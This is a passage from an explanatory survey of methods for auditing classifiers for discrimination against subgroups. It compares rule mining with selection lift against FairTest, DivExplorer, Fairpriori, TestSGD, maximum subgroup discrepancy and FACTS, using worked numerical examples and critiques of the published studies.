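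A smaller experiment seems more encouraging at first. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole. The participants decided alone, with simulated AI advice, and with that advice plus a simulated chart of the AI's racial bias. For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute difference between the parole denial rates for Black and white candidates. The average difference fell from 27 percentage points when participants decided alone to 19 with advice and 14 with advice and charts.

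However, the participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts, and gaps based on fewer decisions are larger by chance. Someone who tossed a coin for every candidate would have average gaps of 27, 20 and 14 points, almost identical to the study's results. The fall in the racial gap is therefore not evidence that the charts made anyone fairer, although Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers. Accuracy stayed at about 60%, and participants rated the version with charts as harder to use.

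Reviewers may also misunderstand what an interface shows them. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested a fairness dashboard for a job-matching system on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, but the median score on a test of how the dashboard's measures worked rose only from 40% before they used it to 43% afterwards. How well participants thought they understood the measures depended on how familiar they already were with such material, not on how well they actually understood them. A reviewer could find the right subgroup in IFAC's interface and still misread a selection lift of 0.68.

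### A test with known fair labels

To check whether IFAC flags the right people, a researcher needs to know which decisions were unfair, and the income and court data do not contain this information. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) presents a dataset that does. It has two labels for each person, a fair one that the person deserves and a biased one from decision-makers who were prejudiced against men. The biased labels come from a study in which people predicted grades.

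Researchers had previously simulated such pairs of labels. According to the fuller account of the dataset, *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, simulated data are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. With the new dataset, a researcher can train a classifier on the biased labels and measure how well it predicts the fair ones. Lenders's doctoral thesis includes both IFAC and the dataset, but the experiments with IFAC use only the income and court data.

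A test of IFAC could work like this, with made-up numbers. A classifier trained on the biased labels predicts the bad outcome for 200 men, 40 of whom have a good fair label. IFAC flags 50 of the 200 predictions. Flagging 50 at random would find about 10 of the 40 misjudged men. If IFAC finds 30, the rules and the situation test have picked out unfair predictions much better than chance. The researcher could then flag 50 predictions by a simpler method, such as taking the 50 least certain ones, and compare the results.

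Researchers could also use the same data to test whether IFAC's explanations help reviewers make fair decisions. One group would review the 50 flagged cases with the explanations and another without them, and the researchers would count how often each group's decisions matched the fair labels. Accuracy would be more informative here than in the existing experiments, where a flip that contradicts a biased label counts as an error even though it may be a correction. The bias in this dataset is against men and comes from a single grading task, so a good result would not show how well IFAC detects bias in lending or in court.

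## How rule mining compares with other audits

Audits simpler than rule mining compare a few large groups. Other search methods look for different kinds of groups or a different kind of harm.

### Comparing whole groups

The simplest audit compares a single rate between groups, such as women and men or two racial groups. A classifier satisfies **demographic parity** if it gives the favorable prediction to the same share of each group. It has **equal error rates** if it makes a given kind of mistake equally often in each group, such as wrongly predicting "low income" for the same share of high-earning women and high-earning men.

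These comparisons use all the data, so they can detect small gaps. Suppose an auditor has predictions for 1,800 women and 1,800 men, and about half of the predictions are "low income". With the z-test and the 0.01 threshold described earlier, a gap of 4.3 percentage points is significant. In a context with 18 women and 18 men, the gap would have to be 43 points. The auditor also runs only a few tests, so false alarms are rare.

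Rule mining can miss a disparity that is obvious in a whole-group comparison. The classifier in the opening example predicts "low income" for 83% of white women and 57% of white men, but a rule about all white women would fail the filters of Lenders and colleagues because its confidence is below 85%. However, a rate for all women shows almost nothing about a subgroup that makes up 2% of them. Lenders argues that auditors should look for the parts of the data where a system discriminates instead of expressing its fairness as one number. Since a whole-group comparison takes little effort, it makes sense to run one first and then search for subgroups.

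Selection lift is a version of demographic parity. *Fairpriori* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2024) lists conditional statistical parity, which requires equal rates of favorable predictions across groups once legitimate factors are held equal. A selection lift of zero meets this criterion within one context, provided that the attributes in the context are legitimate grounds for the decision.

Neither measure distinguishes correct unfavourable predictions from wrong ones. Suppose the classifier predicts "low income" for 90 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men in a context. If every prediction is correct, the women do earn less. If 60 of the women have high incomes, the classifier misclassifies 50 of them, or 83%. Selection lift is 0.50 in both cases. Error rates distinguish the two cases, but to calculate them the auditor needs the true outcomes, which a bank lacks for people it refused.

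The auditor also has to choose which error rate to compare. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. As Zhou and colleagues recount, COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that the audit should compare the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be wrong, and that COMPAS was not biased on that measure.

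Both sides could be right because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a score rates 1,000 people from each group, and in each group it identifies 60% of the reoffenders and 60% of its high-risk ratings are correct. It would rate 510 Black defendants as high risk, 204 of them wrongly, which is 42% of the 490 who do not reoffend. It would rate 390 white defendants as high risk, 156 of them wrongly, which is 26% of the 610 who do not reoffend.

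### Searching with a decision tree

Some early alternatives to rule mining were designed to avoid listing every combination of attributes. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) searches for subgroups by splitting the data the way a decision tree does.

1. **Divide the data.** FairTest sets aside part of the records for testing.
2. **Measure the link.** In the rest, it measures how strongly the sensitive attribute and the outcome are related, for example by the difference between women's and men's refusal rates.
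3. **Split.** It tries splitting people by each attribute and keeps the split whose parts have the strongest average link. It repeats this within each part until no split helps, the part has fewer than 100 people or the description becomes too long.
4. **Test.** It checks each context on the records it set aside and corrects for the number of tests with the Holm-Bonferroni method, a refinement of the Bonferroni correction.
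5. **Report.** It ranks the significant contexts by the lower end of their confidence intervals and leaves out any context whose gap is no larger than that of a wider group containing it.

Step 2 uses the same arithmetic as selection lift when there are two groups and two outcomes. But FairTest sets cut-offs for numbers such as age automatically, so the auditor doesn't have to define bands. It can also handle numerical outcomes, such as the size of a prediction error.

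Tramèr and colleagues simulated the pricing of Staples, an office-supply retailer that gave discounts to online customers who lived near a rival's shop. Nationally, 6% of both poorer and richer customers got the higher price, but among white Californians, 8% of poorer customers and 4% of richer ones did. They also planted ten disparities in data on about a million artificial customers. FairTest reliably found strong disparities affecting a few hundred people, and it reported only planted ones. On the Adult census data, the search returned 108 subgroups, of which 57 passed the significance test and 10 appeared in the report.

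Tramèr and colleagues also compared FairTest with the itemset approach of Ruggieri and colleagues on the income gap between women and men in the Adult data. The itemset approach needed four to eight times as many contexts to find gaps as large as FairTest's. However, they drew itemsets at random instead of searching exhaustively, and an exhaustive search would by definition include the largest gap in the records it searches.

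The advantage of a tree depends on the number of attributes. With 15 attributes, there were 84,000 contexts that contained at least 100 people and were defined by no more than five attributes, few enough for a computer to check easily. With 40 attributes, there were over 200 million such contexts.

A tree can also miss a disparity that rule mining would find. Suppose women do 40 points worse than men among urban part-time workers and rural full-time workers, and 40 points better in the other two combinations. If the four combinations are equally common for both sexes, there is no overall gap among part-time workers, full-time workers, urban residents or rural residents. FairTest splits a group only if the link between sex and outcome is stronger in at least one of the parts, so it would stop before reaching the four combinations.

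### Mining errors instead of predictions

Later programs returned to listing combinations of attribute values, partly because mining had become fast enough. *Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) introduced DivExplorer, which searches for groups where a classifier has an unusually high error rate, such as a high false positive rate.

1. **Mark the records.** Each person who is truly negative gets one mark if the classifier wrongly labels him or her positive and another if it does not. The program ignores people who are truly positive.
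2. **Mine and count.** It searches for frequent itemsets and adds up the marks as it goes.
3. **Subtract.** It calculates each itemset's false positive rate and subtracts the rate for the whole dataset. The result is the itemset's **divergence**.

In 6,172 COMPAS records, the overall false positive rate was 8.8%. With a minimum support of 10%, the subgroup with the highest divergence was Black men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences. Their false positive rate was 30.8%, 22 points above the overall rate.

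#### Dividing the divergence among the items

The 22 points combine the effects of race, sex, age and prior offences, because the comparison is with all defendants, including those with no record. DivExplorer uses **Shapley values**, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members, to divide this total among the items. An item's share is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the items.

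Suppose the false positive rate is 2 points above average for women, 4 points above for salespeople and 20 points above for saleswomen. If "female" is added first, it contributes 2 points and "sales" contributes 18. If "sales" is added first, it contributes 4 points and "female" contributes 16. Averaging over the two orders gives 9 points for "female" and 11 for "sales", which sum to 20. For the group of Black men, prior offences contributed the most, followed by race, and sex contributed little.

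These shares do not measure causes. If two items always occur together, each gets half the credit it would get alone. In a city where everyone in one district was Black and nobody elsewhere was, race and district would split the divergence between them, and both could look less important than they are.

#### Comparing a group with everyone can hide a disadvantage

Pastor and colleagues call an item "corrective" if adding it to a group's definition brings the group's rate closer to the overall rate. In one of their examples, the group is people with no prior offences and a short stay in jail, and the corrective item is being Black. The group's false positive rate is 4.4%, half the overall rate of 8.8%. For Black people in the group it is 8.5%, so their divergence from the overall rate is almost zero, even though the program wrongly labels them high risk about twice as often as it does the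 group as a whole.

Extended lift, calculated on errors, would show this disadvantage (8.5/4.4 = 1.9). An auditor can also find it in DivExplorer's output by subtracting the context's divergence from the subgroup's, which gives the extended difference of 4.1 points.

An advantage of using one comparison rate for all groups is that splitting a wide age band can't hide a divergence unless the parts fall below the minimum support. At least one part always has a divergence as large as the whole band's. Selection lift doesn't guarantee this because its comparison group changes with the band. In the earlier example of salespeople aged 50 to 69, splitting the band at 60 made a 36-point gap disappear.

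#### Small groups and long lists

DivExplorer tests every combination above the minimum support. Slice Finder, a similar program from 2019, stops extending a group once the classifier does badly enough on it. Pastor and colleagues compared them on 50,000 artificial records in which a classifier made errors only when three attributes had the same value. DivExplorer found both of the three-attribute combinations in four seconds. With its default settings, Slice Finder took 4.5 times as long and returned six two-attribute combinations. It found the right ones when the researchers raised its threshold for stopping. They built the data to contain this kind of pattern, so the test does not show how often stopping early matters in practice.

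With a minimum support of 1%, DivExplorer took under 20 seconds on five of six datasets and under 150 seconds on the German credit data. To shorten its list, it can drop an itemset if removing one of its items changes the divergence by less than a set limit. A limit of 5 percentage points reduced 4,534 itemsets from the Adult data to 40. This is risky in a discrimination audit because if being a woman added 4 percentage points to a group's error rate, the version of the group that mentions sex would disappear from the list.

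When testing for significance, DivExplorer also reduces the estimates for very small groups. If both members of a group of two have the bad outcome, it estimates their rate as (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 75% instead of 100%. But it does not correct for the number of itemsets it tests.

A follow-up paper, *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021), lowered the minimum support for the COMPAS data to 1.75%. The highest false positive rate was then 68%, for men under 25 with more than three prior offences. This group makes up about 2% of the data, or over 100 people, but the rate covers only those who did not reoffend. The reported test statistic implies that there were about 22 of them, 15 of whom were wrongly rated high-risk. The paper also extends the method to rankings, such as the order in which employers see applicants.

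Pastor and colleagues tested whether people could use DivExplorer's results. They trained a classifier on altered COMPAS records so that it was biased against people over 45 charged with misdemeanours, and asked 35 computer science students to find the affected subgroup. Of the students who saw DivExplorer's output, 89% identified the subgroup at least partly, compared with 20% of those who saw only example cases. The difference is large, but the students were split into four groups, and 89% corresponds to only eight people out of nine.

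#### Fairpriori

Fairpriori, the 2024 program by Zhou and colleagues, adds a similar calculation to the Apriori algorithm. For each itemset, it counts a numerator and a denominator and reports how far the resulting rate is from the rate in the whole dataset. The user can choose among four measures, including demographic parity.

Its default settings exclude small groups because they require at least 50% support and allow at most two items. In a test on a model trained on COMPAS data, they produced only three groups, each defined by a single attribute. Zhou and colleagues then lowered the minimum support to 25% and found that the model predicted a low risk for 56% of all defendants but only 36% of Black men.

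They also found that low-risk predictions were correct for 77% of all defendants who received them and 68% of the Black men who did. They conclude that the model is more likely to classify Black men as future reoffenders, but this second result suggests the opposite, because low-risk predictions were wrong more often for Black men and those errors favoured them.

Users should also check the formulas. "Predictive equality" usually means equal false positive rates, the measure ProPublica used. But Fairpriori's version divides the false positives by everyone the model labelled positive, which gives the kind of figure Northpointe defended.

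Fairpriori is fast when the minimum support is high. On COMPAS records it took 0.068 seconds, compared with 330.66 seconds for Themis, a tool from 2017. On 101,762 hospital records of people with diabetes, it was usually faster than FairFictPlay, the program of Kearns and colleagues, but slower at the most demanding setting (27.06 seconds against 16.66). Even that setting required groups to contain at least 10% of the records, or more than 10,000, so the tests do not show how Fairpriori performs on small groups. Fairpriori also has no significance test. Calculating rates without sampling eliminates error only for the records in the dataset, though Zhou and colleagues make the claim without that limit.

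### Groups defined by sensitive attributes alone

The methods in this family look for subgroups such as "older Black women" and compare them with the rest of the population or with the whole population. They do not compare people within the same context, such as an occupation, so they can find a disadvantage that comes from the context itself. For example, if a classifier treats all salespeople badly and most salespeople are women, these methods can find a disadvantage for women. They would miss a subgroup such as older saleswomen unless occupation counted as a sensitive attribute.

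#### TestSGD

*TESTSGD* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) describes a program that mines such groups and compares each one with everyone else. To get more cases, the program makes slightly altered copies of real records and runs the model on them until the margin of error for the gap between the group and everyone else is at most 5 points. It also works on text. For example, one model rated 13.0% of comments containing both "gay" and "taoist" as toxic, compared with 6.5% of the others.

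Rule mining can report a large gap that depends on very few people. In a bank's marketing data, the largest gap was by age: the model predicted that 3.3% of clients aged 10 to 89 would take up a savings product, compared with 41.5% of those aged 90 or over. The minimum support of 5% applies only to the group named in the rule, here the younger clients, so the finding depends on the bank's few clients aged 90 or over and on altered copies of their records. The margin of error accounts for the number of copies but not for how few real people they come from.

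TestSGD also reports only the size of a gap, not its direction. In a model trained on COMPAS data, the largest gap concerned men over 40 who were Hispanic or of "other" race. The model predicted a high risk for 20.7% of them and 83.1% of everyone else, so these men were better off. Zhang and Wang retrained the model to reduce the gap, which fell from 62.4 points to 4.2 because the model now predicted a high risk for 80.9% of these men. The rate for everyone else rose slightly, to 85.1%.

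The tests took between 18 seconds and 19 hours, depending mainly on the number of sensitive attributes and whether the data were text.

#### Learned auditors

Kearns and colleagues audit a classifier with a learning program that searches for a formula to pick out badly treated people. The formula typically gives each sensitive attribute a weight and selects everyone whose total exceeds a cut-off. Their FairFictPlay algorithm alternates this program with a second one that adjusts the classifier, so it can repair unfair treatment as well as find it.

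Such a formula can describe groups that no single rule can. Suppose a classifier treats people badly if they have at least two of three characteristics: being female, being over 60 and being non-white. One formula covers all of these people if it gives each characteristic a weight of 1 and uses a cut-off of 2. Rule mining would need three overlapping rules, and each might fall below the minimum support.

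The formulas are harder to explain, especially if the weights are not round numbers. When Zhou and colleagues ran FairFictPlay on their COMPAS model, it returned a gap of 8.5 points and a list of ones and zeros showing who was in the group. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) describes groups of this kind as much less suitable for real applications than simple combinations of attributes.

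#### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

That paper proposes **maximum subgroup discrepancy**, which looks for the combination of sensitive attributes whose share differs most between two sets of people. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) applies it to the people a classifier accepts and those it refuses. For a group S,

discrepancy = |share of S among the refused − share of S among the accepted|

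The 2026 paper proves that this is a multiple of a measure from Kearns and colleagues, so both are highest for the same group. If w is the group's share of the population, q its refusal rate and r the overall refusal rate, then

discrepancy = w × |q − r| / (r × (1 − r))

The measure therefore weights each gap by the size of the group. Suppose a bank refuses 4,000 of 10,000 applicants.

| Group | Refused | Share of all refused | Share of all accepted | Discrepancy |
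|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 45 (90%) | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 point |
| 3,000 people | 1,500 (50%) | 37.5% | 25.0% | 12.5 points |

The larger group has a discrepancy 12 times as high, although the bank treats its members much less harshly. If the bank refused 40% of each group, it would refuse 300 fewer people in the larger group and 25 fewer in the smaller one, also a ratio of 12. Maximum subgroup discrepancy is therefore good for finding where a classifier does the most total harm, but poor for finding small groups that it treats very badly.

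The weighting also makes the measure less sensitive to chance, because a few unlucky decisions in a tiny group hardly affect it. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) presents a Python toolkit that implements the measure. The toolkit also tests whether the bias against one chosen subgroup stays within a set tolerance. An auditor could use this test after finding a small group by another method.

### How hard it is to reverse a decision

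Recourse is a person's ability to get the good outcome by changing something about themselves, such as their occupation or working hours. Two groups can have the same refusal rate even though one has much easier recourse. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues, 2023) presents FACTS, a method for auditing recourse.

FACTS considers only people with the bad prediction. It mines their records for contexts that occur among both women and men, and mines the records of people with the good prediction for changes to try. It applies each change to everyone in a context, runs the classifier again and counts how many predictions become good.

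One FACTS result on the Adult data concerns salespeople aged 41 to 50 whom a classifier had predicted to have low incomes. Changing their occupation to a managerial one reversed the prediction for 31 of 78 men (39.74%) but only 5 of 72 women (6.94%). Selection lift cannot detect this difference because everyone in the comparison started with the same prediction. FACTS, however, cannot show that the classifier predicts low incomes more often for women.

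Kavouras and colleagues define recourse fairness in several ways, which can disagree. If the auditor looks for a change that works for at least 30% of each sex, the salespeople rank as the most unfairly treated context, because such a change exists for the men but not for the women. If the change must work for at least 70%, none exists for either sex, and the context counts as fair.

Averages can mislead too. In a made-up example with two groups of five employees, the average effort needed to get a promotion is 2 in one group and 2.2 in the other. The second average is higher only because one person needs 6. If nobody can manage more than 2, 60% of the first group and 80% of the second can get the promotion.

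Some of the changes, such as getting older or getting married, are unrealistic or inappropriate as advice. Judging how difficult the others would be requires expertise, so Kavouras and colleagues also offer definitions that ignore difficulty. A successful change in the data shows only how the classifier would respond, not that a saleswoman could get a managerial job.

### Finding groups without demographic data

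All the methods so far need each person's sensitive attributes to name a protected group. Two recent methods look for badly treated groups, then work out who is in them.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that sorts people into clusters and identifies the clusters that an algorithm treats differently. The researchers tried it on a risk-profiling algorithm that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, had used on students. The tool identified students in vocational education and students who lived close to their parents. Aggregate figures from the national statistics office showed that both characteristics were associated with a non-European migration background.

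The last step uses outside statistics, as the redlining calculation does, but the tool finds the relevant characteristics itself. An auditor could then use the redlining calculation to find a lower bound for the protected group's refusal rate. The tool is available as a Python package and, for people who do not program, as a web application.

KM and Jain also search without labels, but they measure how much information about each person PCA loses when it compresses the data, rather than how a classifier treats people. They look for the split into two groups that maximizes the difference in this loss, then describe the groups with rules.

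In a test of the method on 2,000 student records with 36 attributes, the reported division placed 742 students (37%) in the badly represented group. The most frequent two-item rules for such groups had lifts between 1.21 and 1.54. At a lift of 1.54, 57% of the students who match the rule are in the badly represented group, so the rules describe the group only loosely.

The groups also varied between runs. KM and Jain ran the search 30 times from different random starting points, and the overlap between the resulting groups, measured as described earlier for near-duplicate rules, was mostly between 0.53 and 0.64. They consider this broadly consistent, but two groups of 1,258 students (the size of the larger group) picked at random from the 2,000 would have an overlap of about 0.46. The method may help someone check a dataset before training a classifier, but a single run is weak evidence that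 a particular group is at a disadvantage.

### Choosing an audit

Nobody appears to have directly compared selection lift on a classifier's predictions with any of these methods. FairTest's comparison with random itemsets comes closest, but it used recorded incomes rather than a classifier's predictions. The choice of method therefore has to rest on what each one measures.

Rule mining with selection lift suits an auditor who has no true answers yet and wants to compare people in similar jobs or circumstances. Its rules are also easy to show to someone reviewing an individual decision. If reliable true answers are available, DivExplorer is better because it separates mistakes from correct predictions, but the auditor should subtract the context's divergence before drawing conclusions about race or sex. FairTest's procedure is better when there are dozens of attributes or when false alarms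 would cause serious problems. An auditor who mines rules could also use FairTest's last two steps.

TestSGD is the only one of these programs with a ready-made way to define groups for a text classifier. A regulator concerned with the total number of people affected could use maximum subgroup discrepancy, and a lender that has to tell refused applicants what to change could use FACTS. None of these searches is enough to explain why two groups differ, so an auditor with that question needs the causal methods discussed earlier.

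The table compares the methods that use sensitive attributes.

| Method | Groups it can find | Compared with | True answers needed? | Treatment of chance | Computing cost | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-group metrics | Large groups chosen in advance | Another group | Only for error rates | Few tests, large samples | Negligible | One gap per pair of groups |
| Rule mining with selection lift | Any frequent combination | Others in the same context | No | One test per rule, no correction in Lenders and colleagues' version | Rises steeply as minimum support falls | Readable rules, often too many |
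| FairTest | Contexts that a tree reaches, at least 100 people | Others in the same context | Only for errors | Separate test data and a correction | Up to a minute for a million people | A short ranked report |
| DivExplorer | Any frequent combination | The whole dataset | For error rates | One test per itemset, no correction | Seconds to minutes | Readable groups, with each item's share |
| Fairpriori | Any frequent combination, large ones by default | The whole dataset | For three of its four measures | Minimum support only | Under 30 seconds for large groups | A table of groups and rates |
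| TestSGD | Combinations of sensitive attributes | Everyone else | No | Margin of error on altered copies | Seconds to 19 hours | Readable rules, without the direction of the gap |
| Learned auditors | Groups defined by a weighted formula | The whole population | For error rates | Gaps weighted by group size | 17 seconds in the hardest test against Fairpriori | A list of members or a formula |
| Maximum subgroup discrepancy | The combination with the largest weighted gap | Accepted against refused people | No | Gaps weighted by group size | Needs an optimisation program | One readable group |
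| FACTS | Frequent contexts among refused people | The other sex or group in the same context | No | A test for one of its definitions | Many runs of the classifier | Changes that work for one group and not the other |
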